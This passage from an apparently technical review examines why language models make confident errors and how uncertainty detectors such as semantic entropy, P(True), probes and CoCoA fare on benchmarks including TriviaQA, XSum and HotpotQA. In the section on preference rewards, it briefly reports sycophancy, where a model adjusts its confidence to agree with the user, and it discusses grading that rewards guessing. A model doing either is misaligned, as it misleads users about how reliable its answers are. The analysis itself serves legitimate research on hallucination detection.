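That figure can be calculated from the results of Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*. They tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on TriviaQA and on a Chinese question set called CSQA. One analysis kept only questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the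 share of right answers when the score is constant. By this calculation, 25% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers on TriviaQA were wrong, and 14% of ERNIE's. On CSQA the figures were 44% and 23%.

### Losses by type of detector

For each model, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a collection of science questions.

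They tested three scores that need no training. The first averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second is P(True), posed as a choice between "A. True" and "B. False". The third is semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 0.5. They also trained probes, small neural networks that take in the model's hidden state (the numbers inside the model as it processes a token) at the last token of the answer. Probes learn from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so they could pick up signs of error that don't appear in the output. They could also learn quirks of one dataset, so the researchers tested each probe on both the dataset it was trained on and the other one.

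The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA. In each cell, the first figure is for inconsistent errors and the second is for self-consistent errors.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 0.86 → 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.91 → 0.44 | 0.91 → 0.45 |
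| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three untrained scores on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, in all four models. P(True) is the best of the three on self-consistent errors. On SciQ, every detector again does worse on self-consistent errors, but for Qwen2.5-14B all three untrained scores fall between 0.53 and 0.55, with P(True) the lowest.

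Across both datasets, the drop is 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy, 0.15 to 0.23 for token probability and 0.09 to 0.15 for P(True). For probes it is 0.06 to 0.14 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.08 to 0.18 on the other.

P(True) does much better here than in the LM-Polygraph tests, which used models of similar size. Those tests used base models, while the models here are instruction-tuned and mostly newer, so model size may not have been the main reason P(True) did poorly in the LM-Polygraph tests.

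### How much of the loss is built into the test?

Suppose semantic entropy uses the counting version and the same samples that sorted the errors. Every self-consistent error then has an entropy of zero, so it ties with each unanimous right answer (half a success) and ranks below every other right answer. If a share $u$ of the right answers is unanimous, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u$$

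This AUROC can't exceed 0.5, whatever the model or the questions, so a result near or below chance is largely guaranteed before anyone runs the experiment. It also depends only on the right answers, so it gives no information about the errors. An AUROC of 0.45, for example, would mean that 90% of the right answers were unanimous.

The formula only approximates the test results, since two of the eight semantic entropy results are slightly above 0.5. Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples instead of 15, and some versions of the score also use sequence probabilities, which differ between questions even when all the samples agree.

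Sorting the errors also raises semantic entropy's score on the inconsistent ones. Every inconsistent error has at least one dissenting sample, so that test set excludes most of the errors semantic entropy would have missed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 0.92 is therefore higher than semantic entropy would score on all the model's errors, and the 0.52 is lower. The gap of 0.40 comes mainly from dividing the errors by nearly the same quantity that semantic entropy measures.

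Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that vary, and its inventors never claimed that it could find confident errors. Yeom and colleagues point out that the original work treated confidently wrong outputs as a separate problem.

A fairer test would use errors that weren't selected by sampling. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC was 0.58. Probes on the same benchmark had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. So semantic entropy can be close to useless even when the choice of errors doesn't guarantee that result. But TruthfulQA is an extreme case, since people often repeat these misconceptions confidently.

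The other detectors' losses are harder to attribute to how the errors were sorted. The sorting rule uses neither P(True), which comes from a separate prompt, nor the hidden states that the probes take in. P(True) and the probes both do worse on self-consistent errors, so whatever makes a model repeat an error also seems to make the error's P(True) score and hidden states more like those of a right answer.

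Token probability is in between. A model that writes the same wrong words 16 times in a row must give them high probability, which is enough to cause some of the drop. But answers that agree in meaning can differ in wording, and therefore in probability. For Llama and Mistral, the score still has an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, so right answers tend to have somewhat higher token probabilities than repeated wrong ones. For the two Qwen models, the AUROC is between 0.46 and 0.55, which is little better than chance, if at all.

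The comparison would be cleaner if the right answers were also restricted to unanimous ones. Tan and colleagues' test sets include right answers on which the samples disagreed, and these tend to look more uncertain than the errors. The single-meaning analysis by Ma and colleagues removes them. Semantic entropy is then zero for every question, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Ma and colleagues' own score, which averages logits (the raw numbers a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities), has an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the same questions. The model's output therefore differs between unanimous right and wrong answers, but only slightly.

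Probes lose the least performance on confident errors. When trained on TriviaQA, they still separate most of its self-consistent errors from right answers, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Probes trained on SciQ reach only 0.69 to 0.79 on the same errors. Tan and colleagues get better results by adding the hidden states of a second model, but their conclusion that a model's own hidden states can't provide enough signal to detect self-consistent errors is stronger than their figures support.

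Even these figures may overstate how well a probe would do in practice. The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error, so the one tested on self-consistent errors had been trained on no other kind. A developer would probably train a single probe on all of a model's errors. In the nine models above, 68% to 95% of errors are inconsistent, and a probe trained mostly on those might do worse on self-consistent ones.

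### How the mix of errors changes the ranking

A benchmark normally contains both kinds of error, and its AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Let $f$ be the share of errors that are confident. A randomly chosen wrong answer is a confident error with probability $f$, and its chance of scoring above a randomly chosen right answer is then the AUROC on confident errors. With probability $1 - f$ it is one of the others. So

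$$\mathrm{AUROC} = f \times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{confident}} + (1 - f) \times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{rest}}$$

Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove a general form of this rule in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. They study risk scores for people, such as predictions of who will reoffend, with groups defined by race or sex, but the mathematics is the same.

The rule holds only if both AUROCs use the same population of right answers. Tan and colleagues put equal numbers of right answers in their two test sets. These may not be the same answers, but random draws from one pool would be close enough. The proportion of right to wrong answers doesn't matter, because AUROC compares one of each at a time. Both AUROCs must also use the same score, so the rule doesn't apply to the probes, because the researchers trained a different one for each kind of error.

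The next table applies the rule to the three untrained scores for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Only the first and last columns are measured results. The columns between them give calculated results for hypothetical benchmarks that mix the same errors in different proportions.

| Detector | $f = 0$ | $f = 0.2$ | $f = 0.43$ | $f = 0.6$ | $f = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.522 |
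| Token probability | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.802 | 0.778 | 0.751 | 0.731 | 0.684 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.842 to token probability's 0.801 when a fifth of the errors are confident, but 0.682 to 0.713 when three fifths are. The two scores cross near $f = 0.43$, where $f$ is the fraction of errors that are confident. By coincidence, P(True) crosses both at almost the same point, so the whole ranking reverses there. Researchers testing the same scores on the same model would therefore recommend semantic entropy if their benchmark fell below that point and P(True) if it fell above.

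On TriviaQA, the crossing point between semantic entropy and token probability varies widely by model, from 0.21 for Mistral-12B to 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-14B. Semantic entropy and P(True) cross earlier, between 0.15 and 0.20 in all three models. At Qwen2.5-14B's actual share of 21%, P(True) would score slightly higher than semantic entropy, 0.82 to 0.81.

The rule can also test explanations for a drop in AUROC, such as Chauhan's suggestion that detectors do worse on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash than on Llama-3-8B because more of the stronger models' errors are Entrenched. On TriviaQA, he found that AUROC fell from about 0.8 to 0.65–0.68. For a score that loses as much on confident errors as semantic entropy does, $f$ would have to rise by at least 0.3 to explain that drop. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, $f$ rose by 0.11, so either it rose much more in the commercial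 models or something else contributed.

The mix of errors seems to vary between benchmarks. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by apparent cause. They classed 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA as "wrong knowledge", meaning the model had learned a false association and strongly favoured it, compared with 7.2% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They warn that these percentages are not strictly comparable, because the sorting procedure differed between benchmarks.

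Tong and colleagues' detector results also show that the mix of errors can't explain everything. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the rule with the measured share of 21% predicts an AUROC of 0.84 for semantic entropy, but they measured 0.708. Differences in sampling, grading and the choice of questions could contribute to the gap. On GSM8K they measured 0.503. If wrong knowledge were the only source of confident errors, semantic entropy should have done better there than on TriviaQA. Either many of the GSM8K errors that don't come from wrong knowledge are confident too, or semantic entropy is poor at separating even the varying errors from correct answers when the answer depends on a chain of calculations.

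## Why do models give high probability to wrong answers?

Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely, so a falsehood that is common in the training text gets high probability. This doesn't explain why a model can give high probability to a wrong answer when it gives the right one under another prompt, or why instruction-tuned models tend to give their errors higher probability than base models do. Researchers have blamed these on the training that follows pretraining, grading that rewards guesses, reasoning before the answer, and false statements in the prompt. There is good evidence that later training narrows the range of answers a model gives, but it is less clear that this makes wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

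### Falsehoods in the training text

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, divide the causes of factual errors by whether uncertainty reveals them. Uncertainty should reveal errors that occur because the model lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, because sampling is too random, or because the model strays from a text it was given. But uncertainty can be low when what the model has learned is wrong or out of date. Wang and colleagues write that these errors usually call for editing the model's stored facts or training it further.

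Pretraining can produce these errors even when it works perfectly. It adjusts the model to give the training text the highest possible log-probability. Take the earlier question about the lightest widely used structural metal, and suppose that a share $s$ of the passages answering it name aluminium, while the rest correctly name magnesium. If the model gives aluminium probability $q$, the average log-probability is

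$$s \log q + (1-s)\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = s$. If nine passages in ten name aluminium, the ideal model gives it a probability of 0.9. That is an accurate estimate of what people write, and more training on the same text would not lower it.

Models can also give high probability to outdated answers. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. It answered "Joe Biden", which was true when its training text was written. The paper lists first-token logits of 30.6 for "Joe" and about 25.8 for each of the next two candidates, which gives "Joe" a probability of about 0.98.

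Their detector results also fit this account. For three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the form of the answers, so misconceptions may not explain the whole gap. Misconceptions can also sometimes be detected from the model's output. A score computed from raw logits had an AUROC of 0.79 on TruthfulQA for Gemma3-12B, but only 0.54 for Fanar1-9b, a model designed mainly for Arabic.

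Learned falsehoods can't explain the CHOKE errors, which occur on questions the model can answer. They also can't easily explain why Mistral-Instruct gives its errors higher probability than Mistral-7B does, since both models had the same pretraining.

### How rewards sharpen the distribution

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, trained on people's choices between answers, gives each new answer a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on such choices, without a second model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits subjects like mathematics, a program checks the answer and supplies the reward.

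A simple case shows why rewards push a model towards certainty. Suppose a base model is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, and on questions like this one the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. The model is well calibrated. Now give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks the likelier answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

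which is highest at $q = 1$. In pretraining the best value was the true frequency, because log-probability punishes a model heavily for ruling out something that then occurs. The reward has no such term, so the model does best by always giving its best guess.

In practice developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best new probability of answer $i$ is

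$$q_i \propto p_i \exp(R_i / \beta)$$

where $p_i$ is its starting probability and $R_i$ its expected reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds on the likelier answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its probability from 0.6 to 0.92. It is still right only 60% of the time. On the other 40% of such questions, the model now makes an error with a probability of 0.92.

A reward based on people's preferences can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

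In the two-answer case, an answer that is likelier than another before sharpening is still likelier afterward, so a score based on exact probabilities would lose its calibration but keep its AUROC. Scores based on samples can get worse in both respects. If sharpening raises the likelier answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.92, the chance that ten samples all give that answer rises from 0.6% to 42%. Many questions on which the model originally gave the two answers similar probabilities would then look the same as questions on which it gave one answer nearly all the probability.

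Wang and colleagues came close to testing this by sampling answers from the base model Mistral-7B at several temperatures. A low temperature sharpens the distribution without changing what the model has learned. Their score, effective rank, uses the spread of the model's hidden states to estimate how many different meanings ten sampled answers contain. Its average AUROC over four datasets fell from 0.78 at temperature 1 to 0.68 at temperature 0.1. A version of P(True), which doesn't depend on disagreement between samples, stayed at about 0.70 to 0.71. Changing the temperature only approximates tuning, because tuning also changes which answers the model prefers.

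### Base and tuned models compared

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. They compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, and the tuned model was clearly less so. The plots don't show how reliably either model gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

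More recent comparisons mostly agree. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models under all three methods of asking for their confidence. This holds with or without the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a prompt), so the conversational format can't be the whole cause.

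The same study tests whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers show the model a question with a possible answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own. P(True) also relies on a model's judgment of an answer, so its results may depend on whose turn contains that answer.

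The narrowing can be measured on its own with a task that has no right or wrong answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model can produce outputs that follow a stated distribution. It measures the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. A model that is asked for fair coin flips and writes "heads" 90% of the time has a distance of 0.4.

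OLMo-2's developers released the full training pipeline, so the researchers could follow the model through every training stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. About two fifths of the increase came before any training on preferences or rewards. The tuned version of Mistral-7B had a distance 0.26 higher than the base model's, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. So rewards can't be the only cause of the narrowing. One possible reason is that example conversations usually contain a single answer to each prompt, so the model never sees the range of answers other people might have given.

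Further training doesn't always make a model worse at sampling. Continuing a base model's pretraining on text other than instructions did not, but instruction tuning the same base model raised the distance to 0.540. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on the two targets with five options, so tuning seems to strengthen a tendency that is already there.

The narrowing may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, and combining answers across paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers varied more with the wording. A tuned model could therefore keep giving one answer to one phrasing and a different answer to another. CHOKE errors fit this pattern. Taking more samples under the same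 prompt would not reveal that the answer depends on the wording.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study of 80 models by Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and tested three uncertainty scores:

- one minus the length-normalised probability of the whole response;
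- a number that the model states when asked how uncertain it is;
- a rating, by another language model, of hedging words such as "probably" in the response.

They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

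Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The tuned Qwen3 models had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC than their base versions, for all three scores and across model sizes. Tao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves uncertainty estimates.

That conclusion rests on a single model family, because the study included base models only for Qwen3. The prompt may also have put those base models at a disadvantage, since it asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a statement of uncertainty in a set format, which base models are not trained to follow. The probability score covered the entire response, so it reflected the wording of the explanation as well as the choice of answer. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports the opposite result for base models that were also asked for their confidence, so the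 prompt may not be the whole explanation. At the least, the Qwen3 results mean that tuning doesn't always make calibration worse.

The rise in AUROC is easier to reconcile with the other studies, because most of them measure only calibration. Tuning could make a model overconfident overall while improving its ability to judge which answers are right. That would fit the finding that P(True) works better in instruction-tuned models than in base ones.

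Some researchers use the base model as a reference for correcting the tuned one. *BaseCal* (2026) does this using the tuned model's hidden states, and cites earlier work in which Luo and colleagues rescaled the tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature. Such methods make sense only if the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one.

The choice of reward also affects calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a reward that depends on the gap in probability between the most probable tokens. Training with this reward improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration, at least on questions where the model's more confident reasoning tends to be right.

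### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace many wrong answers to the way benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, the expected score from guessing is

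$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, guessing pays when the chance of being right is over 50%. With a penalty of 3, it pays above 75%. The table gives the expected score from guessing in each case. Declining always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
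| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Benchmark scores influence training indirectly, because developers want high scores and choose methods and model versions accordingly. The argument that benchmarks reward guessing explains why a model answers when it could decline, but not why it gives a wrong answer high probability. A guess with a 20% chance of being right gets the same expected score whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99.

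The sharpening described above is also needed to explain the high probability. When right-or-wrong grading is the training reward, it favours answering over declining, and giving the single best guess every time.

A penalty for wrong answers would fix only the first of these. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 0.2 points on average, and giving a less likely one earns less. The model therefore scores highest by giving its best answer with probability 1, and one in five of those answers will be a confident error. Removing that incentive would require scoring the probabilities themselves, as the log-probability objective does in pretraining.

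Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. This works when the model has some indication that it lacks the answer. It doesn't help when the training text has led the model to assign a probability of 0.9 to a misconception.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It is hard to isolate the effect of this reasoning by comparing different models, because they usually also differ in training data and methods. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) instead compares Qwen3 with itself, with reasoning turned on and off. It tests the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, taking eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Both modes have had the same post-training, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing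 the chain but can't show how reinforcement learning had already changed the model.

He measured how much the wrong answers to a problem agree. If $n$ of the samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same answer. If five samples are wrong and their answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0 if they are all different. Althoubi averages it over problems with at least two wrong samples.

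The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. The first three benchmarks in the table have open-answer math problems, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
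| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

If reasoning had no effect, all ten comparisons would show a rise by chance about once in a thousand times. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they come from only two sizes of one model. Many of the individual results also have wide uncertainty, as Althoubi acknowledges, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one rise.

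The index still rose when Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. He added this restriction because reasoning could solve the easier problems and leave errors on harder ones, where wrong answers may agree more anyway. He excluded AMC at 32 billion parameters because only seven problems qualified. The index rose in all nine other comparisons, with a median rise of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction.

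Reasoning increases repeated errors as a share of all errors but reduces their number, because the model makes far fewer errors overall. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Multiplying these counts by the collision index gives the expected number of problems on which two random wrong answers match, which is about 44 without reasoning and about 13 with it. Tan and colleagues' largest Llama model also made fewer repeated errors than the 8-billion-parameter one, but they were a larger share of its errors.

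Overall, reasoning slightly lowered the AUROC of a detector that measures agreement between samples. On MATH-500, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. On the other four benchmarks, it fell by about 0.06 for both models.

Althoubi trained a linear classifier on MATH-500 to predict correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this signal had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. He concludes that with reasoning on, higher confidence in the answer predicts an error. He attributes this to the reasoning chain determining the answer before the model writes it down. The log-probability then reflects how strongly the chain determined the answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

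The reversal is weaker evidence than the rise in collisions. The classifier uses six signals, so the weight on log-probability measures what log-probability adds to the other five, which include agreement and length. That weight can be negative even if log-probability on its own is higher for right answers. The reversal also didn't occur at 32 billion parameters, where the weight was negative both without reasoning (−0.080) and with it (−0.379).

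Other findings on reasoning and confidence seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues report that reasoning reduced the proportion of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Althoubi cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Both can be true if the first figure is a share of all predictions. A model that makes fewer errors can make fewer overconfident predictions overall, even if it assigns higher confidence to each remaining error.

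### False statements in the prompt

A model can also take a false answer from text in its prompt. This matters for systems that search for documents and pass them to a model, and for AI agents that reuse their own earlier output. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible falsehoods. The three models they tested then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

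With a false passage, few or none of the 15 sampled answers were right for most questions. Some questions went from mostly right without a passage (more than 60% of samples) to mostly wrong with the false one (fewer than 40%). On these questions, uncertainty became lower and less spread out in all three models, although it should have risen if the models had detected the conflict between the passage and what they had learned. The effect was strongest in Gemma3-12B and weakest in Fanar1-9b.

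The uncertainty in this experiment is not the same as low token probability. Zhou and colleagues take the $K$ largest logits at each token, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and compute

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

One analysis treats large logits as evidence for the answer. It then averages the lowest token uncertainties in each response, so the comparison describes the part where the model was most certain.

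Their example about the US president shows how $EU$ differs from probability. When given a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, Qwen2.5-7B adopts the false name, and the largest logit rises from 30.6 to 45.3. On the five tokens they list for each case, $EU$ falls from 0.045 to 0.033, while the probability of the first token rises from about 0.98 to almost 1. But adding 10 to every logit in the case without a passage would lower $EU$ to 0.031 without changing any probability. A fall in $EU$ therefore doesn't prove that the model gave its wrong answers higher probability, although it did in this example.

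A model can give high probability to a wrong answer because it closely follows a supplied passage that is wrong. Its confidence is reasonable if the task is to answer from the passage. Wang and colleagues' division of causes doesn't cover this case well. They list failure to follow the supplied text among the causes that uncertainty can reveal, but here the model does follow the text. On a benchmark that supplies passages, as one common version of HotpotQA does, a low uncertainty score may mean only that the answer fits the passage.

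## Why does the same score look better on one benchmark than on another?

A detector's score on a benchmark can depend on the kinds of errors models make, the length of the answers, how often the model is right, and how many answers count as right. For the base model Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy has a PRR of 0.549 on TriviaQA and 0.033 on XSum, so it is fairly useful for trivia questions and almost useless for summaries. Scores also differ among question-answering benchmarks. Most explanations for this are inferences, because researchers have seldom changed one property of a benchmark while keeping the others fixed.

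### One model on seven benchmarks

In the CoCoA paper, Vashurin and colleagues tested a dozen scores on three base models, using the datasets and prompts of the LM-Polygraph benchmark. The datasets include CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The table gives PRRs up to 50% rejection for Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers, with the model's average quality in brackets. Pairwise dissimilarity is one minus the average similarity between samples, and CoCoA is the paper's own score.

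| Benchmark | Quality measure | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Pairwise dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AlignScore with the reference answer (0.69) | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.622 | 0.597 |
| CoQA | AlignScore with the reference answer (0.50) | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.353 | 0.349 |
| MMLU | Accuracy (0.59) | 0.508 | 0.229 | 0.342 | 0.485 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy (0.55) | 0.324 | 0.375 | 0.309 | 0.372 |
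| XSum | AlignScore with the article (0.85) | 0.328 | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.378 |
| WMT14, French to English | COMET (0.86) | 0.342 | 0.297 | 0.250 | 0.456 |
| WMT19, German to English | COMET (0.87) | 0.456 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.582 |

Apart from CoCoA, the best score is pairwise dissimilarity on TriviaQA and CoQA, semantic entropy on GSM8K, and sequence probability on the other four benchmarks. Someone would therefore recommend comparing samples after testing only on TriviaQA, but token probabilities after testing only on XSum. These changes in ranking are better evidence of the benchmark's effect than the differences between rows, because the quality measure also changes from row to row.

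The order of the scores depends on the model as well as the benchmark. For Mistral-7B, the same score comes first on every benchmark, although its lead on GSM8K is only 0.001. For Falcon-3-7B, sequence probability is slightly ahead on TriviaQA, pairwise dissimilarity is ahead on WMT19, and the two tie on XSum. Semantic entropy also does better on XSum for Falcon (0.164) than for Llama or Mistral (0.008).

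Answer length probably explains the result on MMLU. If the answer is a single letter, it has only one wording, so its token probability is already the probability of its meaning. Sampling then gives a rough estimate of a probability that the model outputs exactly. For Mistral and Falcon, sequence probability and perplexity have identical PRRs on MMLU, as they would if every answer were one token long.

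CoCoA multiplies a score from the answer's token probabilities by the answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ samples:

$$u = -\log P(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y, y_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity between the answer $y$ and sample $y_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama, this combination is the best of the four on XSum and both translation sets, and at most 0.025 behind the best elsewhere. It is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which signal will work. But if all the samples agree with the answer, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the product, whatever the token probabilities. A self-consistent error therefore still gets a low uncertainty score, and CoCoA's higher PRRs must come mostly from other errors.

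In CoCoA, using plain probabilities instead of logarithms makes little difference on TriviaQA, where the PRRs are 0.612 and 0.597. It makes a large difference on XSum, where the PRR for Llama is 0.031 with plain probabilities and 0.378 with logarithms. Vashurin and colleagues tried both versions and concluded that the choice matters little. The two forms of sequence probability rank answers identically when used alone, but CoCoA multiplies them by dissimilarity, which can change the ranking. Plain probabilities likely do badly on XSum because the probability of a whole summary is tiny. Thirty tokens at a probability of 0.7 each give about 0.00002, so one minus the probability is practically 1 for every summary. The score then depends on dissimilarity alone, which has a PRR of 0.024 on XSum.

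The best way to compare samples also depends on the benchmark. The paper's main results use a model trained to rate the similarity of sentences. Replacing it with a natural language inference model slightly improved CoCoA's result for Llama on TriviaQA, from 0.598 to 0.606, but worsened it on WMT14, from 0.454 to 0.352. A similarity measure chosen on trivia questions can therefore suit short answers better than translations.

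### TriviaQA compared with HotpotQA

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested the same models and methods on 500 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. All the methods work only from the model's text. The models reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers.

The table compares semantic entropy, computed from five samples at temperature 1, with the confidence a model states after its reasoning. In each cell, the first figure is for TriviaQA and the second for HotpotQA.

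| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% → 26% | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% → 35% | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 56% | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% → 62% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.12 |

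HotpotQA is much harder for all four models. Their low accuracy suggests that they answered without the supporting passages. But their errors aren't consistently harder to detect. Semantic entropy does worse on HotpotQA for the two Qwen models and better for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini.

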